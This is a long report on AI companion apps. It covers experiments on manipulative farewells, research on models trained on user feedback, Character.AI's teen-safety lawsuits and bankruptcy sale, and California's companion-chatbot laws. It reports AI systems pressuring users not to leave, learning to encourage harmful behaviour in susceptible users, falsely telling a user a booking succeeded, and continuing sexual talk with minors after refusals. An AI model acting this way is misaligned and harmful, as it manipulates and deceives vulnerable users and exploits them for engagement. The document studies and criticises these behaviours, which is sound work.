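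After a plain goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average, about one message for every four people, and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The widely repeated claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by "up to 14×" comes from this comparison, because the increase of 3.37 messages is a little over 14 times the baseline. The multiple is large mostly because the baseline is close to zero, and people stayed only about 80 seconds longer. The other four replies kept people for only 26 to 47 extra seconds.

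The plain goodbye gave participants nothing to answer. The experiment didn't test a harmless question, such as whether they wanted a reminder tomorrow, which would probably also have drawn more messages. The experiment therefore shows that these replies keep people talking, but not how much of the effect comes from pressure and how much from giving people something to respond to.

Participants were also leaving because a pop-up told them to, and they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. People with their own reasons to leave may be harder to keep talking, while people in love with a companion may be easier. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes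 and found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after either. This suggests the tactic doesn't need much of a relationship to work, but the comparison can't show how well it would work after two years.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants in the first experiment rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. In a statistical analysis, curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply on messages, words and time. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not for any increase in time, which fits people typing a quick retort and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of these effects.

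This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because people rated their feelings only after they had finished talking, and the researchers could randomly assign Jessie's reply but not people's reactions to it. The second experiment gives firmer support because it compared feelings between randomly assigned groups. The promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57 with or without it.

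The enjoyment questions measured whether people had expected to enjoy continuing, not whether they did enjoy it. The answers show that this expectation wasn't why people stayed, but some may still have enjoyed the extra minute. A company that judges its companion by the number of messages can't tell those users from the ones who were arguing with it.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply, to see what people said in the extra messages. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely. Politeness was just as common among people whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, one of whom offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite. One participant, told that Jessie existed solely for them, answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

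Much of this engagement, then, came from people who were still trying to leave. They followed the manners they would use with a person.

### Which replies make people want to quit

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange from an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others. The table shows their answers alongside the behaviour of the people who had talked to Jessie.

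| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ending | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

Restraint and emotional neglect put people off most and made them more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and had no detectable drawback. Participants were reacting to an imaginary app, and people who say they would quit may not. But some participants in the first experiment had complained unprompted on Reddit, calling the companion "clingy" and "possessive".

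In De Freitas's data, participants rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a plain ending, but they didn't mind it enough to want to leave. This supports a narrower claim than the one he made to Karpas, that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when it works through curiosity.

Noticing the manipulation may still help users leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a webinar summary that shares the study's title, adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots as a source of mental health support, had learned about manipulative goodbyes and said the knowledge "has started to push me away from those platforms". Warnings did not help people using slanted writing assistants, but they may work better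 here because users can learn to recognise a particular kind of sentence that appears when they try to leave.

### Whether these replies are manipulation

"I exist solely for you" fits the definition of manipulation well because it exploits the user's judgement. It gives the user a false reason to stay, since many other people are using the same model, and it works only on users who are kind enough to worry about the companion.

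The promise of one more thing fits for a different reason. It offers the user something for staying but withholds it, so she can't judge whether it is worth her time. In the experiment there was nothing to withhold, because the researchers had written the line in advance and GPT-4 had to come up with the "thing" after a participant asked for it. Suppose the user tells Mara she is going to bed, and Mara answers that it has just realised something about Anna. Few people in the middle of a family quarrel could put the phone down then, whether or not the realisation was worth hearing.

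"You're leaving already?" is a much weaker case, and it was the most common type of reply in the audit. If a sceptic excluded the replies that used only this tactic, between 246 and 273 of the 374 would remain, so the five apps would still have answered about a quarter of farewells with something stronger.

Friends also say such things, and the human writing that models are trained on contains many reluctant goodbyes. Nobody has measured how often people respond this way to each other, so the 37.4% can't be compared with a human rate. But a host who asks whether a guest is leaving already is usually a little sorry to see them go, so the guest learns something true from the question. The apps produced the same sentence after four exchanges with GPT-4o, which was a stranger to them.

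Another defence is that users who choose a dramatic character, such as a jealous vampire, should expect it to resist a goodbye. This may explain some of the results for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers picked popular characters at random and could have included dramatic ones. It explains less about Replika, which offers each user a single companion and still replied manipulatively to nearly a third of farewells. A user who says she is logging off is also no longer speaking as part of the story, so the companion could let her go and resume the scene the next day.

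Developers may not have intended any of this. Their intent affects how much they are to blame, but the replies could be manipulative without it, because the definition of manipulation concerns how an influence works on the person who receives it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines "engagement manipulation" by its effect, as patterns of output that steer users towards longer, repeated or unintended interaction.

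### How a model could learn to do this unprompted

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish what causes the behaviour. A developer could have written clinginess into the persona instructions, or another user could have done so on apps where users create the characters. The model could also be imitating dramatic dialogue from its original training text, or later training could have rewarded such replies.

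Experimental work from before the audit supports the last possibility. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected new conversations and trained the model towards the replies these users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

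In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made the setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement. The descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage that 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

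Some invented numbers show why such a small group is enough. Suppose that most users rate sound advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0.2, while the susceptible 2% rate sound advice at 0.3 and encouragement at 0.9. A model that gives everybody sound advice earns an average of

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790.

A model that encourages only the susceptible users earns

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

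Encouraging everyone would do very badly, with an average of 0.214. But if the model can distinguish the two groups, it loses nothing by treating them differently, and training will favour the small gain. The same applies to goodbyes. If a plea to stay annoys most people but works on one user in fifty, training that rewards long conversations will favour using the plea on that user, as long as something in her messages or the companion's stored notes identifies her as someone it works on.

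Williams and colleagues found this hard to prevent. Mixing in safety training had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but made the behaviour subtler in another. In that setting, an assistant that couldn't complete a booking had learned to tell the user falsely that it had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected any of these changes.

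The researchers simulated the users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often it does. The researchers got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A later paper, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), makes the simulations somewhat more credible. It trained models to win over simulated audiences, such as buyers or social media users, and reports evidence that what the models learned carried over to the preferences of real people.

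### Two signals from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the Meta AI chatbot to write replies that users would mark with a heart emoji. The strongest training raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but the model also began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it at every turn.

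People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chatbot then learned to produce goodbyes, which nobody at Meta wanted. This is good evidence that a model trained on users' reactions can develop an unplanned habit around farewells, although this habit was the opposite of the one in the audit. The trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

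The other account describes a training signal that favours replies that keep users talking. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated aim of increasing engagement. For the main training reward, paid annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used it to help choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

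A reply that stops someone from leaving would score well on that ten-minute signal, regardless of what the user thought of it later. Nie and colleagues gave the signal a secondary role and ran safety checks at several stages, and their account doesn't show that the characters became clingy. But a one-week test is unlikely to detect a user who tolerates the pleading for a month and then deletes the app.

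A signal like this can also reward replies that don't keep anyone talking. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, as they did after romantic messages. A model that predicts continuation from past chats would learn this association, just as Meta's model learned to associate "bye" with hearts. It would then give claims of sentience a high score, whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

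### What companies gain from a longer goodbye

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and extras, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three give companies a reason to hold on to users. The incentive is most direct with advertising, because the company can sell each extra minute. A subscriber pays the same however long she stays, so the company gains from a longer conversation only if it makes her more likely to renew. But the audit's results don't clearly follow how the apps earn money. Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps, while Replika, which the researchers don't list among the apps with advertisements, had more than twice that rate. The audit also found no manipulative replies from one wellness app, but a single app is too small a sample to show that a company's purpose makes the difference.

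Companies have a reason to remove pleading and role-played grabbing, because customers can leave over such tactics. They have less reason to remove the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest and bothered them least. Complaints could therefore have an effect similar to that of the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, removing the crude version of a behaviour and leaving one that users are slower to object to.

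General-purpose chatbots may already discourage users from leaving, in a milder way. One interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. Such questions are often useful, and users can ignore them without being rude to anyone. The paper objects that human conversations have natural stopping points, and that therapists deliberately leave time between sessions for people to practise coping alone. A companion that always asks another question takes away the pause in which a user might do that.

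Public Citizen (2026), an American campaign group, goes further and calls the design of companion products inherently deceptive. Changing how apps respond to goodbyes would not answer that objection. But Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 farewells, so companion apps can avoid at least this part of the problem.

### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025, the American advocacy groups Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Replika's maker, Luka. Chow (2025) reported the filing in the *Time* article *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*.

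The Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode allege that the marketing and product design of Luka, which makes Replika, are deceptive and break the law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the advertisements target vulnerable people with promises of therapeutic benefits that no clinical evidence supports. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, called Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". According to Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026), the 67-page complaint also accuses Luka of using faked testimonials and manipulative prompts to sell upgrades.

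These are campaigners' accusations in a petition for an investigation, not findings that anyone broke the law. The FTC took up the wider subject that September, ordering seven companies with companion chatbots to explain how they make money, measure engagement and test for harm, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Such orders are used to gather information and are not accusations against the companies.

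In the farewell audit, Replika's replies to 62 of 200 goodbyes are evidence that the app put emotional pressure on people who wanted to leave, at least when the researchers tested it. The audit provides no evidence about the testimonials or health claims in the complaint. Billen's word "engineered" also implies a plan. To establish that, the FTC would need Luka's instructions to the model, its training signals and the results of its own tests.

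## Character.AI, its teenage users and its bankruptcy

In the farewell audit, Character.AI pressured departing users slightly less often than Replika did. Other accusations against it are much more serious, because many of its users were children and at least two of them died by suicide after long conversations with its characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has since chosen a buyer for the app, who would also take over adult users' conversations.

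### Characters written by strangers

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (no connection to Julian De Freitas, who ran the audit) founded Character.AI in November 2021 after building chatbots at Google. By January 2024 the service had 3.5 million visitors a day, the vast majority of them aged 16 to 30.

To make a character, a user writes a description in the character's own voice, a greeting and some sample dialogue, and can then publish the character for others to use. People who chat with it can rate each reply from one to four stars. The ratings mostly affect that character, but they also influence the model's behaviour in general. If someone writes a jealous boyfriend and people who enjoy jealous boyfriends give his replies four stars, a 13-year-old who finds the character gets a companion whose behaviour strangers have written and rewarded.

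The role-play has no set plot or ending, and the user or the character can take the story anywhere. A game studio can read every line of its dialogue before release, but Character.AI could only filter replies as the model generated them and delete characters after complaints. It removed several that imitated real teenagers who had died. The characters also included children's cartoon figures and supposed psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

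### Why teenagers may be more exposed

It is hard to say how many children use Character.AI. Gallup's survey of young people left out anyone under 15. State officials say minors hold about 2.1 million of the app's more than 21 million American accounts, but this figure presumably leaves out children who gave a false date of birth, and it misses those who use someone else's account. Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app through his account, under supervision.

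Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, draw on developmental research that describes adolescence as a time when people try out identities, become more independent, change how they relate to their friends and learn to cope with frustration and conflict. A companion could interfere with learning to cope with conflict. If a 14-year-old quarrels with her best friend, the friend may sulk for days, and making up takes the nerve to apologize. A character can be friendly again as soon as she types the next line. If she turns to the character instead, she may avoid working through one of her first quarrels, whereas an adult has usually been through many already.

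Teenagers' growing independence also makes AI companions more attractive to them. They may want comfort or advice without telling a parent, and they can talk to a chatbot without anyone's permission or an appointment.

This reasoning is plausible, but it is based on what adolescents need to learn, and researchers have not measured the harm in a comparable trial. The largest trials of companions enrolled adults, and few ethics committees would let researchers assign 14-year-olds to talk with a romantic chatbot for a month. Age may also matter less than isolation, since the survey of Character.AI users in *Nature Human Behaviour* linked heavy use to lower well-being among people with few confidants. A simpler reason to worry about minors is that earlier studies cited by Namvarpour and colleagues documented chatbots that continued sexual conversations after a user had said they were underage.

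### From Garcia to Kentucky

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after several months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app. She alleged that it lacked proper safeguards and had addictive features designed to keep people talking. She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's founders that August and licensed its technology.

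The company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She had to assume for that decision that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish why Sewell died.

Other families also sued, including two from Texas who alleged in December 2024 that the app had seriously harmed their children. One of them said a chatbot had brought up self-harm with their 17-year-old son unprompted. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and related ones on undisclosed terms. The settlement is not an admission of fault, and no court has decided whether a chatbot contributed to the death in either Garcia's case or the Raine family's case against OpenAI.

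Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in the same month, alleging that it had endangered children and broken consumer protection law. In October the attorney general released previously secret parts of the complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that these parts describe conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to hurt themselves or to diet dangerously. They also describe a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre about abusive replies, so the company had at least one warning if the email is genuine.

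The complaint says that some of the users were children, but it doesn't give their ages or explain the circumstances of each conversation. Oberoi tried to get similar replies from the app and couldn't. This is only slight evidence in the company's favour, because a single tester would almost certainly miss behaviour that occurred in one conversation in ten thousand, and because the company had added safeguards since 2025.

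Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 because characters had presented themselves as licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. One had allegedly claimed a licence to practise in the state. A transcript can show what a character claimed but not why a child died, so the state's case should be easier to prove than the families' claims.

In its bankruptcy filing, Character.AI listed possible liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators among the reasons it could no longer support its business.

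### The ban on open-ended chat

In December 2024, Character.AI gave under-18s a separate model, filtered both their messages and the characters' replies, and told users when they had been on the app for an hour. It also reminded users more clearly that characters aren't real people. Some users complained that the characters had become dull.

Less than a year later, the company decided that this wasn't enough and, from November 25, 2025, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters. They could still read their old chats and make videos and images. The company described these as "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It later added ways to direct users to help if they mention suicide or self-harm.

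The effect of the ban is hard to judge. Kentucky's examples come from 2025, so most or all of them may predate the ban. To find out whether it helped, researchers would have to follow teenagers who lost access and see whether they slept better or saw more of their friends, or moved to another app. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general pointed out that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

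The clearest evidence so far is about what teenagers who relied on the service lost. In one of the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, a user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform after it asked to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. Several posters supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else with it.

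### What teenagers wrote on Reddit

These posts come from a collection of 895,600 that Namvarpour and colleagues gathered from 260 Reddit communities. The researchers searched it for signs of attachment, distress or overuse. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written each matching post, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers and exams. The model also copied out relevant passages, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original post exactly. They grouped the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into seven themes.

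In a check on 1,000 posts, the model was correct for 95% of the posts it classed as written by teenagers, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The numbers also don't measure how common any problem is, because the researchers searched for problems, and a search for words like "fun" would have found different posts. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers guilt, stigma, lost study time and loss of control. The posts concern several services, including Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI as well as Character.AI. The study is useful mainly for its detail, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers.

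One proposal is that three features of companions together make the relationship feel mutual. A companion responds immediately to what the user has just said. Its memory gives the two of them a shared past. It also has a name, a manner and apparent feelings, so it seems like a person. Characters in novels have personalities but can't answer the reader, while the early chatbot ELIZA could answer but had no history with its user.

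Suppose a boy tells a character that he has failed a maths test. An instant reply of "that sounds awful" is comforting. If the character adds that he had been dreading the test since Monday, it seems to have been following his week. If it then says it missed him during the test, he may feel he owes it some time that evening.

The researchers offer this as a way to think about the posts and did not test it. The British trial, which assigned memory at random, found that memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but no more likeable. Perhaps memory matters less while people are getting to know a companion than later, when that memory fails. One Reddit user described repeatedly reminding a character of things, which it then forgot. Another wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back.

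### What helped and what went wrong

Teenagers used companions to practise things that felt too risky to try with people. One tried different pronouns in chats and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit them. Another rehearsed romantic conversations until they had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Some found it easier to describe panic as a scene in a story than to explain it to someone directly. Maternal characters made at least one user feel cared for.

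In the case of the crush, the practice led to a conversation with a real person, much as it did in Elizabeth Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations. But another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Some of the women who built their own companions also had feelings that persisted even though they knew the facts. Some characters acted upset when users said they would be away.

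Many complaints were about characters that ignored what users had asked for. One user had set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another told a character that they were underage, and it kept using sexual language. When a user told a character to stop, it replied that it would continue. Users sometimes had to edit the chatbot's messages to restore the story they wanted. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that teenagers who are still forming their ideas about intimacy may learn that a refusal is negotiable. They have no evidence on how these users later behaved with other people, but the replies would be a serious failure even if no user learned this from them.

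Other writers described losing control of their time. One was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Grades would not reveal a problem like that. One user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat, and others noticed their personalities becoming more like those of the characters they played. Teenagers have long borrowed mannerisms from fiction and tried on personalities as part of growing up, so a change in personality need not be harmful unless they dislike it, as one of these writers did.

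Users also found that the company controlled their relationships with its chatbots. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another had a panic attack when the site went down. Several tried to protect themselves by copying old conversations into new accounts, and one built a replacement platform with AI coding tools because they couldn't bear to wait.

### The auction

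Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character Technologies was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The next day, Disney had a deal ready. It would pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. The licence is non-exclusive, so the app's owner can still use the technology. Disney did not want the app or the chats, but it was also paying $60 million to hire 66 of the company's employees.

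The company still needed a buyer for the app. On November 14 it picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the "stalking horse", a bidder whose early offer sets a floor for the auction. Smirks and Pangs offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. It would receive $350,000 if another bidder won. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive.

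The judge approved the bidder on condition that the company reveal the backer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs also won the auction on December 1. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid as "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International gives the cash portion as $24.7 million. If both figures are right, the rest of the bid is worth at least $7.3 million and may include liabilities that the buyer will take on, as in its opening offer. The opening $10 million counted only cash, so it is comparable to the $24.7 million.

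The cash would cover about three months of the company's recent losses. Investors valued the business at about $1 billion in 2023. The price may still make sense to a buyer who expects attached users to keep paying. About 206,000 subscribers, roughly 1% of the American accounts, would bring in $24.7 million a year at the original subscription price of $9.99 a month. The new owner would also have to pay for computing, which contributed to the bankruptcy.

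### The states' conditions

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. The standard contract the company filed for bidders in November included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Any protection for users would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

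By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, and it formally objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out its reasons. The chats include sexual conversations with children and adults, and confessions to "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to a profile and an internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data. New York's attorney general had warned in October that a buyer could also acquire voice recordings, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

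The states asked the court to reject these terms, leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, and impose conditions that protect everyone else. They argue that bankruptcy doesn't suspend privacy law. Federal law, for example, requires a company to get verified consent from a parent before passing on the personal data of a child under 13. The company had also told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

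Character.AI replies that the sale is not "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will run the app, and that the data has to move with the app so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. After the auction, the company announced that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer, which meets a large part of the states' central demand.

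The company's promise may not meet all of the states' demands. The states want to protect chats that people wrote as minors, whereas the company has promised to exclude the accounts of users who are under 18. Someone who joined at 14 in 2022 is now 18, and unless the final terms cover her case, the buyer could receive everything she wrote at 14. It could also receive the chats of any child whose account gives an adult's age. The company says the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but that statement is much harder to enforce than a contract term or a court order.

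The court had not approved either sale by December 5, 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hold the hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both sales around December 31.

### Selling a relationship

The states describe the sale as an auction of private chats, while the company describes it as the transfer of a working app. Both are accurate, because the app is worth little without its users, and many of them would have little use for it without their chat histories. One Reddit user thought they could recreate a character on another service but that it would not feel like the same companion. If the court removed every sensitive chat, it would protect users' privacy but take away part of what some of them value most. They might grieve much as Replika's users did after its 2023 update.

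Asking each user would avoid imposing either result on everyone. But the original $10 million deal depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). A buyer has good reason to want such an order, because many people ignore emails about changes of ownership, and the buyer would receive far fewer accounts if silence counted as refusal.

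The new owner would also control the characters. It could change the model behind them, raise the price or bring back features that Character.AI had dropped, subject to the law and any conditions in the court's order. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the opening bid covered the company's advertising accounts as well as the chats and AI models. The states object that nothing in the proposed terms would stop the buyer from using intimate conversations to target advertisements, though the bid doesn't show that it plans to do so.

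An adult who objects can try to delete her conversations before the sale closes, but she would lose the history she shares with her character and couldn't easily check that the company had erased its copy. One of the Reddit users had turned off their chat history in ChatGPT but still suspected that OpenAI was keeping some of it.

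## Laws written for companion chatbots

Character.AI voluntarily stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters, and a new owner could reverse that policy. It would have less freedom to disregard the laws that several governments have passed for companion chatbots since 2025. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, followed a similar law in New York, added rules for minors, and gave injured users a right to sue.

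### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds to ordinary language in an adaptive, human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes some voice-controlled speakers, and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

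An operator has to tell adults that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Mara's user already knows she is talking to an AI, so the developer might never have to tell her.

SB 243's crisis rules apply to users of all ages. Operators may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a hotline or text line, and operators must publish its details. But the law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. The Raine case suggests that a large number of referrals doesn't show that a chatbot handled a crisis well.

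If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to disclose that the companion is an AI, even if nobody could mistake it for a person. It also has to remind the user to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct suggestions of sexual conduct. A 14-year-old who gave a false date of birth may get none of these protections, and one who chats for two and a half hours every night will never see a break reminder.

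From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data, but the counts will be hard to interpret. A company might report 50,000 referrals because many of its users are suicidal or because its keyword filter is crude, and the count leaves out everyone whose distress the filter missed.

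Anyone injured because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. These suits matter because the law doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing it. But a user who never saw a required notice would still have to show that its absence injured her. No cases under the law seem to have been reported by early December 2026.

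### ChatGPT and the Friend pendant

ChatGPT fits the definition fairly easily. It responds like a person, can remember earlier conversations, and many people use it for company. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't help OpenAI much, because it applies only to bots that people use solely for productivity. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots, since it depends on what a system can do rather than on how its maker advertises it.

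The lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter argue that this broad definition could also capture website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot runs on a general model. The shop uses it only for customer service, but a customer starts telling it about her divorce. SB 243 doesn't make clear whether the shop's use or the customer's determines if the law covers the chatbot.

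The exclusion for voice-controlled devices covers a stand-alone speaker and voice command interface that acts as a voice-activated assistant, doesn't sustain a relationship, and doesn't produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that only sets timers and plays music would qualify. The Friend pendant wouldn't, because it stores memories to sustain a relationship, and the owner who woke up in hospital hoping that her pendant was okay plainly had feelings about it. Amazon's Bee, which turns what it hears into notes and reminders, has a better claim to the productivity exclusion.

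So Friend is almost certainly a companion chatbot in California, but the law's duties are hard to apply to it. Break reminders are required for "continuing companion chatbot interactions", a phrase the law doesn't define. A teenager who wears the pendant from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. should get about five reminders a day if constant listening counts as interaction, but may get none if only spoken exchanges count. The crisis protocol applies when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, and it is unclear whether this includes telling a human friend while the pendant listens.

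SB 243 also doesn't address the recording of that friend. Its disclosure rule might still protect her, because it covers any reasonable person who interacts with the chatbot. If the pendant joins a conversation through its new speaker, someone across the table could briefly mistake its voice for that of a person on the phone.

### Adam's Law

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a stricter bill that would have restricted children's access to companions was also awaiting his decision. He vetoed it, largely siding with the technology groups that had lobbied against it, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). In a message reprinted by the California Legislature, Newsom supported the bill's aim but objected that its restrictions on conversational AI were too broad.

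Eleven months later, on September 10, 2026, he signed another bill, SB 1119, which contains many detailed restrictions. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, took part in the negotiations.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reprints the law, which keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. From July 1, 2027, companions open to under-18s must by default have no memory of past conversations and send no push notifications. A child can use one for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place for a child whose account isn't linked to a parent's. Operators have some leeway on memory for users aged 16 and 17 if they prevent the memory from reinforcing conversations on risky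 topics.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, expressing romantic interest, or claiming to be conscious or have emotions. The same duty covers encouraging the child to rely on the companion for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

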